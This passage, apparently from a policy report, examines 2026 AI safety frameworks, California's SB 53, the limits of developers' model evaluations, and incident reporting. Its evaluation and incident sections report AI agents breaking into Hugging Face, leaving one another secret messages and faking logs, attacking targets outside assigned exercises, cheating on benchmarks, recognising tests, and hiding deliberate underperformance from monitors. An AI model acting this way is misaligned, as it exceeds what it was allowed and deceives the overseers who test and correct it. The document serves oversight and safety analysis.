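Some developers removed the figures that let outsiders check their promises. xAI's December framework allowed it to deploy a system only if its dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. In June 2026 xAI replaced this lenient but checkable limit with a general statement about keeping risks acceptable with a margin of security. Google DeepMind had made a similar change in September 2025, before the law took effect. Its threshold for models that speed up AI research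 had referred to progress accelerating to, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate. The revised threshold dropped the figure and the dates and referred only to "historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

#### Changes the company does not mention

SB 53 requires a developer to justify a material change to its framework, but the developer does not have to list each commitment it altered. Zhu measured how much this leaves out. He called a change announced if someone who read only the company's explanation would learn what had changed and in which direction. If the company named the subject but not the direction, he called it partly announced, and otherwise silent. His stricter measure is:

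silent revision rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, for example, 27 of the 86 material changes (31 per cent) were silent and another 31 were only partly announced, so 67 per cent were not fully announced. Across the eight revisions that came with any explanation, 30 per cent of material changes were silent and 64 per cent were not fully announced. The remaining four revisions were all xAI's, and Zhu found no public explanation for any of them. One of these, in June 2026, made 44 material changes by his count while SB 53 was in force. Whether the law required xAI to justify that revision publicly depends on what counts as a "material modification" of the whole framework, which the statute does not define.

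The law has not obviously made companies more forthcoming. Under the stricter measure, the rate was 60 per cent in three revisions before 2026 and 67 per cent in five since. With so few revisions, the difference could easily be chance. Longer explanations did not solve the problem either, as Anthropic's explanation of more than 14,000 words in February 2026 showed. For its next revision, Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit. The redline showed all five material changes, including two that the company's written explanations had not made clear. Zhu therefore wants the law to require companies to list every change to a commitment and the direction of each change.

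Zhu also found that companies weakened, removed or relocated 75 per cent of the existing commitments they materially changed. They also added 173 new commitments, so a framework can grow longer even as its existing commitments weaken. When these additions are included, just under half of all changes were weakenings.

Zhu's finding that weakenings are silent more often than strengthenings is less secure, and he does not infer an intent to conceal from it. On the stricter measure, which counts partly announced changes as silent, 70 per cent of weakenings and 52 per cent of strengthenings were silent. If those changes are not counted as silent, the figures are 33 and 30 per cent. The finding depends on the distinction between announced and partly announced changes, which is where the coders disagreed most. Zhu was the only human coder. Anthropic's Claude models did the first pass and the repeat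 checks, including on Anthropic's own policy. Zhu acknowledges the lack of a second human coder and has published the material so that others can repeat the work.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" under the Preparedness Framework, according to Fortune (2026). The framework bars OpenAI from releasing a model rated "high" until it has put safeguards in place. In the model report, OpenAI said more cautiously that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but was treating it as "high" anyway.

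The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that some of the required safeguards were missing. It read the framework as requiring OpenAI, for a "high" cyber model, to prevent people from misusing the model and to guard against the model itself acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or concealing its capabilities. The group found no sign of the second kind of protection. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported the complaint and the company's reply on 10 February.

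OpenAI replied that it needed those extra protections only if the model combined "high" cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work by itself for extended periods. It conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the model report. The company had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. But OpenAI had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

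Critics rejected both parts of the defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. (Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, is one of the seven experts who grade OpenAI for the Future of Life Institute.) The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 demands so little.

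Much of the dispute concerned the wording of one rule. A court could settle what the framework meant by reading it alongside OpenAI's earlier drafts and messages, without any advance in testing. If the court accepted the Midas Project's reading, the state would only have to show that the model was rated "high" and that the protections were absent. If it accepted OpenAI's reading, the case would depend on whether the model had long-range autonomy, and competent experts could disagree about that even with full access to the company's records. Vaguer frameworks make it more likely that a case will depend on immature tests.

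Without SB 53, the complaint would have concerned only a broken promise, but under the law it could lead to a penalty. The public documents contained both the "high" rating and OpenAI's reason for leaving out the protections, which allowed an outside group to spot the problem within days. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. It appears to have announced no finding by early December 2026, so no one outside the office knows whether OpenAI's reading would have been upheld.

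Calvin and Johnston made a similar argument in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They told Fortune that the unreleased model involved seemed to have reached "critical", the highest cyber level in OpenAI's earlier framework. OpenAI had promised further safeguards at that level before continuing development. By July, however, OpenAI had designated a new document, the Frontier Governance Framework, as its framework under SB 53. Enforcing the promise directly under the law would first require showing that OpenAI had carried it over into the new document.

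### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, less than three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Under the previous version, Anthropic had promised to monitor each model during training. If a model became as capable as one that required a higher security standard, Anthropic would stop training until it met that standard. A footnote in that version allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection.

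Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay development as needed only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model. It would then need a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, but the obligation ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. So if Anthropic and an equally careful competitor approached a dangerous capability at the same time, the new pledge would let Anthropic continue where the old one could have required it to stop.

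Anthropic explained that it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments" and that some risks needed action from the whole industry. This is a serious argument, because if only the most careful developer stops, a less careful company will still build the dangerous model. But every company in the race can reason the same way, and if they all wait for a competitor to stop, none will. The Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change.

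Anthropic had already weakened the pledge once. In its original 2023 policy, it promised to pause or delay whenever its ability to build larger models outran its ability to follow its safety procedures. In October 2024 it replaced that with a promise to act promptly to reduce risk in the meantime. Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's list of revisions. Anthropic announced the 2026 retreat openly, but did not mention in its long explanation that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of worrying capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

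Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy gives outsiders more information in some respects. The old policy required a full assessment when a model became markedly more powerful or after six months of further refinement. The new version instead requires risk reports every three to six months, which regularly tell readers what Anthropic thinks about its models. However, it drops the company's commitment to stop at a set point.

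SB 53 did not prevent any of this, because it requires a developer to follow only the current version of its published framework. If the policy counted as Anthropic's framework under the law and the company had trained a model past the old limit on 23 February, California could have sought a penalty. Two days later, the same training run might have been lawful, and the state could have asked only whether Anthropic had published and justified the new text on time.

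Even that may overstate the law's reach, because California could probably never have enforced the pledge. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, whose section on revisions follows SB 53 almost word for word. If the law binds Anthropic only to that document, the company could have dropped the pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy without giving the state any justification.

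Other developers loosened comparable commitments. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if another company releases a similarly dangerous system without them. In April 2026 Meta changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", which requires strong evidence that the safeguards work. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

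The law is unlikely to be the main cause, although it gives companies a reason to avoid firm promises. In the twelve revisions Zhu examined, weakenings made up 78 per cent of the material changes to existing commitments before 2026 and 72 per cent afterwards. Competition is a more obvious explanation, and Anthropic wrote it into its new condition.

By July 2026 Anthropic had revised its Frontier Compliance Framework three times. The changes included its risk levels and its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic published a short list of the changes but removed the three earlier versions from the website where they had appeared, so outsiders can't compare the list with the texts.

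## Outside tests: whether reported results were only as good as the developer's own tests

In 2026 outside testers confirmed several results that developers had reported about their own models, but they also got very different results from some of the same models when they tested them differently. Even in an honest report, the developer's scores and conclusions about danger were only as good as the tests behind them. A developer may never have run the test that mattered, or may have run one too weak to bring out what the model can do. The model may have recognised the test and behaved differently. The score may depend on the method chosen, and the developer usually decides which score counts as dangerous.

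Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report published on 3 September with the company's most capable released model. The report includes summaries of outside tests alongside OpenAI's own. Readers can't make this comparison for a developer that publishes no outside results, so the number of examples from OpenAI does not mean that its tests are worse than its competitors'.

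### When the developer did not run the relevant test

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI designed a test of whether Astra would attack systems outside its assignment. The company took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking exercises, and planted a second prize in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, which lets a model think longest before it acts, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on this infrastructure in 55.4 per cent of runs. OpenAI reported that Astra never did, even though it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3 per cent of runs.

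The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built a different test after models had attacked real open-source software projects. It gave Astra hard hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models simulated the whole environment, so no real systems were at risk. According to the summary in OpenAI's card, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. When the institute prohibited internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500.

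These results are compatible because the two tests gave Astra different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI acknowledged that it had tested only two planted services, in unusually difficult exercises, and that a rate of zero in those exercises did not establish how Astra would behave elsewhere. Still, someone who had read only about the planted services would have had little reason to expect a rate of 12 per cent in a similar setting.

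OpenAI's card also has no measurement of a behaviour the company noticed in internal testing: its agents sometimes contacted other agents working for the same user in Codex, its programming tool. The company did measure whether an agent would obey strangers' improper instructions on a simulated message board, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 52 per cent of runs and Astra in none. SB 53 does not require developers to list the tests they did not run, so officials learn of such a gap only if the company volunteers it, as OpenAI did here.

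Outside tests also have gaps. The UK institute did not finish testing how well a monitor could supervise Astra during long tasks, and it noted that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

### Tests that were too weak

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, connects every model to the games through the same plain software, known as a harness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this poor result to the harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also discarded the oldest messages once the record of play passed 175,000 characters.

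OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old messages instead of losing them. The same model then scored 38.3 per cent, compared with the company's estimate of 48 per cent for the average human tester.

In this case the outside testers had underestimated the model, and the developer corrected them. OpenAI had a commercial reason to look for ability that the puzzle-game test had missed. A developer has less reason to look that hard when a low score means it can release a model with cheaper safeguards. If the same fault had affected a test of whether the model could help with biological weapons, the low score would have seemed reassuring.

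Test questions can also be faulty. SWE-bench Verified and its successor, SWE-bench Pro, test a model by having it change real software and then running automatic checks on the result. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that tracking progress in this kind of work is part of the company's Preparedness Framework, so a bad coding test can affect a safety decision.

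By July, OpenAI had also audited SWE-bench Pro and withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent of the public tasks). Five software engineers separately reviewed each of the 286 and found 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 per cent. Because the reviewers looked only at flagged tasks, they could not find faults the filter had missed.

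The faults distort scores in both directions. Some checks require details that the task never mentioned, so a correct solution fails, while others test so little that an incomplete one passes. The best models had reached 80.3 per cent by the time of the audit. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 points of that score. At least ten points must then come from broken tasks, so the best model passed at least a third of those through lax checks, luck or knowledge of the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test after some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

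An independent audit posted on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that models could not fairly solve 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks. That figure leaves out tasks that are too easy to pass, so it supports OpenAI's estimate fairly well. But outside testers offer little protection when they use the same faulty test as the developer. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had moved its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro for what its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* calls "a clearer signal of advanced coding capabilities".

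A test can also be too close to the model's training. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document to redirect an AI agent that reads it. OpenAI trained Astra to resist these attacks with an automated attacker called GPT-Red, then used GPT-Red's tests to measure the improvement. The share of hidden attacks that succeeded fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21 per cent for Astra. Gray Swan, an outside company, used 1,810 attacks of its own and allowed up to 15 attempts in each scenario. By its estimate, the chance of at least one success fell about threefold, from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. Astra was therefore more resistant in both tests, but the improvement was smaller in Gray Swan's. Allowing more attempts explains some of the difference, but Astra may also be better prepared for the kind of attacker it trained against.

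### Models that recognised the test

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined a near-final version of Astra in six simulated environments. At the second-highest reasoning setting, 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples included written reasoning that it was probably being tested, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6 per cent.

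One of Apollo's settings involved simulated research into the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17 per cent), compared with 36 of 100 (36 per cent) for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the summary in OpenAI's card, however, Apollo thought low rates of misbehaviour gave no substantial evidence either way, because Astra so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days. The lower rate therefore may not reflect an improvement in honesty.

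OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by replaying 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models, with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continuing from the same point. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6 per cent of the tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did in 2.8 per cent. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol.

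That check is sensible, but it catches only the suspicions a model writes down, and Astra can control what it writes. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the result is evidence that it can hide underperformance, not that it tends to. Still, OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

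The UK institute confirmed the underlying change with its own test. It asked models to follow odd rules in their reasoning, and Astra complied in 93 per cent of samples, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's figures for reasoning of moderate length were 60.9 per cent for Astra and 16.1 per cent for Sol. The percentages vary with the method, but both testers found a steep rise.

A model that recognises a test can also look more dangerous than it is. In the UK institute's hacking exercises, Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified a mistake in the simulation. If Astra attacks outside targets only when it correctly concludes that they are fake, the 12 per cent figure overstates the real danger. The institute had not settled this when OpenAI published its card, but it noted that in earlier security incidents,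 other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of bounds.

Testers therefore disagree about whether better behaviour is good news. The LessWrong commentary *GPT-6 Astra* argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI presents as progress may be a warning sign. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, had raised a related worry about GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated and concealed misbehaviour obviously enough for its developer to notice. METR wrote that it might become more worried if a later model did much less of this, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

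### One model, several defensible scores

METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR set GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. It cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

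METR calculated the time horizon three times and considered none of the results robust.

| Treatment of runs in which the model cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate already beyond the reliable range |

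Suppose a model attempts a day-long task 20 times, solves it honestly six times, fails four times and cheats ten times. If the tester counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 30 per cent and the model's horizon is shorter than a day. If the tester excludes the attempts that involved cheating, the rate is six out of ten, or 60 per cent, and if the tester counts them as successes, it is 80 per cent. In both these cases the horizon is longer than a day, and the tester has few or no tasks that long from which to estimate it.

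The best method depends on the question. A company that wants to know whether it can trust a model with a week of programming should count cheating as failure. Someone who wants to know whether a model could break out of a restricted system might count it as success, since that requires the ability to find a forbidden route. An agency that received only the figure of 11.3 hours would not know that it depended heavily on this choice.

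The test has also become less informative as models have improved. METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is less than five times the bottom, compared with almost 900 times for GPT-5.6 Sol with the cheating left out.

Astra's scores on the puzzle games depended even more clearly on the set-up. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores on the same day. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9 per cent with a second harness that preserved its private reasoning and summarised long conversations, much as OpenAI had recommended in July. With the second harness and extra reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7 per cent.

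OpenAI gave the higher figure in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. News reports then compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made this comparison without noting that the harnesses differed. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still far above Sol's 7.8.

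ARC Prize now publishes both scores because they measure different things. The standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the other score shows how a model performs with the tools its developer built for it. An official assessing danger would usually need the second, because people who misuse a model will use the best tools they can get.

In one biology test, whether Astra scored above or below the danger threshold depended on how its refusals and partial answers were counted. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific wrote the test's 60 multiple-choice questions, which cover practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra answered 63.3 per cent correctly, well below the threshold of 80 per cent. But it refused or only partly answered many questions, and if each of those is counted as correct, its score rises to 90 per cent.

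OpenAI published both figures and used the higher one as a cautious upper limit. A developer that published only the lower figure could have truthfully said that its model scored below the mark. Testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse would give a better answer than either way of counting.

### Developers that mark their own results

OpenAI sets the levels in its Preparedness Framework and decides whether a model has reached them. In biology, "High" means that a model can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. The company bases its thresholds for this level largely on experts' scores. On a set of 322 virology questions, it set the threshold at 31 per cent, close to what the best fifth of 36 virologists achieved. Astra scored 55.8 per cent, or 63.1 per cent after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. On questions about faulty laboratory procedures, Astra scored 45.4 per cent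 after the same adjustment, below the threshold of 54 per cent.

OpenAI treated Astra as High because it passed three of the four marks. The company also said that two of those tests may have become too easy to be useful. No calculation connects a score of three out of four to how much real help a novice would get, and OpenAI said that laboratory studies with people might change the conclusion.

The next level, "Critical", covers a model that can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole process without a person. OpenAI had been using three tests for this level. For Astra it retired two, introduced three new ones, and found the model below the Critical threshold on all four tests in the new set. OpenAI therefore replaced most of its tests and judged a model by the new ones in the same report, and readers can't use the new scores to see how quickly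 earlier models were approaching the threshold. The company believes the new tests are better, and they may well be. To its credit, it also reported results on the retired tests one last time.

Outsiders gave more support to OpenAI's finding that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used software that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. This kind of finding needs outside confirmation least, because a company that rates its own model as more dangerous has to pay for stronger safeguards, although a reputation for power may also attract customers. Confirmation matters more when a developer concludes that a model is below the threshold.

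METR provided some confirmation of that kind for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not believe that the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, which concerns AI systems taking over AI research. But METR's own measurement had failed, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores from OpenAI, which makes its agreement only partly independent. METR's conclusion also covers only Sol, the older model, so it does not confirm OpenAI's September finding that Astra was below the High threshold for self-improvement, which is lower than Critical.

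METR disclosed that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. The two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

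### The voluntary agreements of May 2026

A government laboratory with early access to models could check developers' results before release, whereas Biden's 2023 order relied on the companies' own red-team tests. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before public release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had made similar agreements in 2024, were continuing under updated terms.

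The arrangement deals with several weaknesses in developers' own tests. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply models with reduced or no safeguards, so testers can measure capabilities that refusals might otherwise hide. Experts from across government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

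Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes, however, that participation is voluntary and that Congress has not given CAISI permanent legal standing. The center had also just lost a director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job. White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer.

Within days the announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Reuters found on Monday 11 May that the link led to an error message, and later to CAISI's home page. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) relays a *Washington Post* account that CAISI had taken the page down the previous Friday because of "sensitivity" at the White House. Officials were arguing over whether the intelligence agencies should have a larger role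 in testing models, and the national cyber director had proposed a new centre for the purpose. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agreements ended.

The next dispute was over publishing the results. On 26 June, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two senior White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing the findings of its frontier model tests. Four days later, the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) made his request public. If the reports were right, the government could compare a developer's results with its own, while everyone else had to rely on the developer. Officials might still benefit, since a company has less reason to exaggerate if it knows CAISI has tested the same model. But outside researchers could not learn from 40 unpublished evaluations whether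 developers' tests tend to be too weak.

### What survives a weak test

A weak test makes any claim about what a model cannot or will not do unreliable. If Astra had scored badly in biology because the testers gave it poor tools, OpenAI's conclusion that it was below Critical would be wrong, and so would any decision to use lighter safeguards. Comparisons between models are also unreliable unless the testers used the same set-up for both.

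Findings that a model can do something are more reliable than findings that it cannot. A tester who gives a model too little time or poor software may miss an ability, but will not usually make the model appear to have one it lacks. For example, when Astra discovers unknown software flaws, the companies that make the software can confirm that the flaws exist without agreeing on a pass mark. A high score still needs a check for cheating, lax marking and answers that the model has seen before.

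The accuracy of a record of testing does not depend on the quality of the test. Two auditors who disagreed about what the results meant could still confirm that Apollo tested Astra for three days and could read the model's reasoning on two of those days, and that METR received a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual restrictions. Counts are just as reliable if the report says what the testers counted. For example, the UK institute recorded 60 attacks in 499 simulated runs, which will remain true even if the simulation proves unrealistic.

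Corrections also belong in this group. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing Astra's card, OpenAI replaced the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had configured the test wrongly. The original scores were unreliable, but the list of tests and the dated note of the change were accurate. Earlier that month, OpenAI had also recorded removing a chart that compared how often models reasoned about their graders.

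SB 53 lets developers omit much of this record, including whether they could veto outside evaluators' conclusions. Developers can disclose all of it even if testing does not improve.

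## Incident cases: which events of 2026 reached governments, and when

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's incident-reporting requirement had been in force for six months. A state official later told lawmakers that the intrusion fell below the reporting threshold. The public learned of it first from Hugging Face and then from OpenAI. Cases like this are good tests of a reporting rule because anyone can compare the facts and dates with the wording of the law, though they are poor evidence of how often AI agents exceed their limits because unnoticed cases are never recorded.

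### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report every "critical safety incident". According to the definitions reproduced by Counsel Stack, an event qualifies if it meets any one of four descriptions:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
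3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first three clauses apply only after harm has occurred. If a thief copied all the weights of the world's most capable model, the first clause would not require a report until someone was hurt. The second clause covers only catastrophic harm, which the act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

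California's legislators used a broader version of the first clause in the same act's whistleblower rules. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* includes thefts of weights that damage only property, and it covers foundation models of any size. That definition helps determine which employees the state protects, since they must be responsible for assessing or managing the risk of such incidents. An employee could therefore qualify by managing the risk of a kind of theft that the company need not report.

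Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. In emergencies with a 24-hour limit, they may report first to whichever authority is appropriate, such as the police, so Cal OES might learn of the most urgent incidents after another agency does.

The report can be very short. Counsel Stack's copy of the reporting section lists four items to include: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but does not have to. For models trained with 10^26 operations or less, the act only encourages developers to report.

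### Why the Hugging Face intrusion fell outside the law

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible. The agents were using GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model in an internal test of hacking ability. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

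The first and third clauses do not cover the intrusion because they require "death or bodily injury," and no one was hurt. Loss of control over OpenAI's models would not by itself trigger the third clause. The second clause does not apply because the known damage was far below $1 billion.

The fourth clause is harder to dismiss. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined its conditions soon after the intrusion and found each open to dispute.

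The first condition is deception. In July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, and Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might simply have used every available means to complete the task. METR's investigation, published in late August, strengthened the case for deception. According to Mission Local, the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

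The second condition concerns the test. The law excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes too far in stating that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. As Arnold and Llerena argue, testing for one behaviour does not excuse a company from reporting another that appears during the test.

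The last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Two competent auditors could agree on every entry in OpenAI's logs and still disagree about whether the law required a report. One could say that agents able to break into a company without human help plainly demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe. The other could reply that this intrusion is still very far from an event that causes 50 deaths.

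Auditors can verify an unauthorised entry into another company's servers, but the fourth clause requires a report only if the event also supports a judgement about catastrophic risk. That is a serious flaw in a reporting rule meant to work before safety tests mature. Arnold and Llerena object that officials need incident reports to make such judgements. The developer makes the judgement first, and if it decides that the incident does not qualify, it files nothing and the state has no record of its reasons.

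Snow's conclusion is defensible but more definite than the law's text allows. Summaries of the law also often omit the fourth clause. For example, the California State Assembly's background paper for the August hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), described reportable incidents as those causing death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. New York and Illinois adopted the same four-part definition, so a similar intrusion in 2027 would raise the same question there.

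Even a compulsory report might have given California little information. OpenAI could have complied by giving a date, a few sentences on what happened, a reason for filing and a "yes" to the question about internal use. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would still have needed to ask, including how OpenAI detected the breach, how long that took, whether similar incidents had happened before, and how well the company had secured its test environment.

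OpenAI answered more questions than that in its voluntary disclosures, but it also limited the outside inquiry. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the problem.

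### When the 15 days would have started

If the fourth clause had clearly applied, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovery to report, but there are at least two plausible dates of discovery, 5 July and 20 July. On 5 July, according to OpenAI's timeline, the company opened an internal security incident after its agents' activity caused an outage. It removed exposed credentials, made other repairs and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. On 20 July it concluded that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

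The agents' hacking on the open internet lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to a Politico article quoted in the Assembly's paper. Whether a prompt report could have reached the state before the attack therefore depends on which starting date is used.

| Date of discovery | Report due after 15 days | Report due after 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July, internal security incident opened | 20 July | 7 July |
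| 20 July, attack linked to OpenAI's agents | 4 August | 22 July |

In November a panel advising Governor Newsom recommended a 48-hour reporting deadline. That deadline would have made little difference if it ran from 20 July, because OpenAI told the public the next day. If it ran from 5 July, Cal OES would have heard about the agents' behaviour two days before the hacking on the open internet began. A shorter deadline would therefore help most if lawmakers also required developers to report the first serious warning, before they know its full consequences.

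Even an early report might not have prevented the attack. On 5 July, OpenAI thought it had dealt with the immediate problem, and Cal OES had no power to stop the tests. The agency could have asked questions or warned other companies, but only if someone there had understood the report within two days.

According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the incident. The reported statement doesn't include a date or the names of the authorities, so it doesn't establish whether any government knew before Hugging Face's announcement.

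### How long the incidents took to come out

California's deadline limits the time between discovering an event and reporting it, but not the time before discovery, which can be much longer. The table shows the two periods separately where the known dates make this possible. It also adds two more OpenAI cases to those involving Hugging Face, Australia's Medicare portal, Anthropic and Google.

| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to a government | Public disclosure | What prompted disclosure |
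|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 9–13 July | Internal incident opened 5 July; attack linked to OpenAI 20 July | Yes, date unclear | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | The victim, then voluntary |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | By 10 September, 84 days later | 10 September or later | Unclear |
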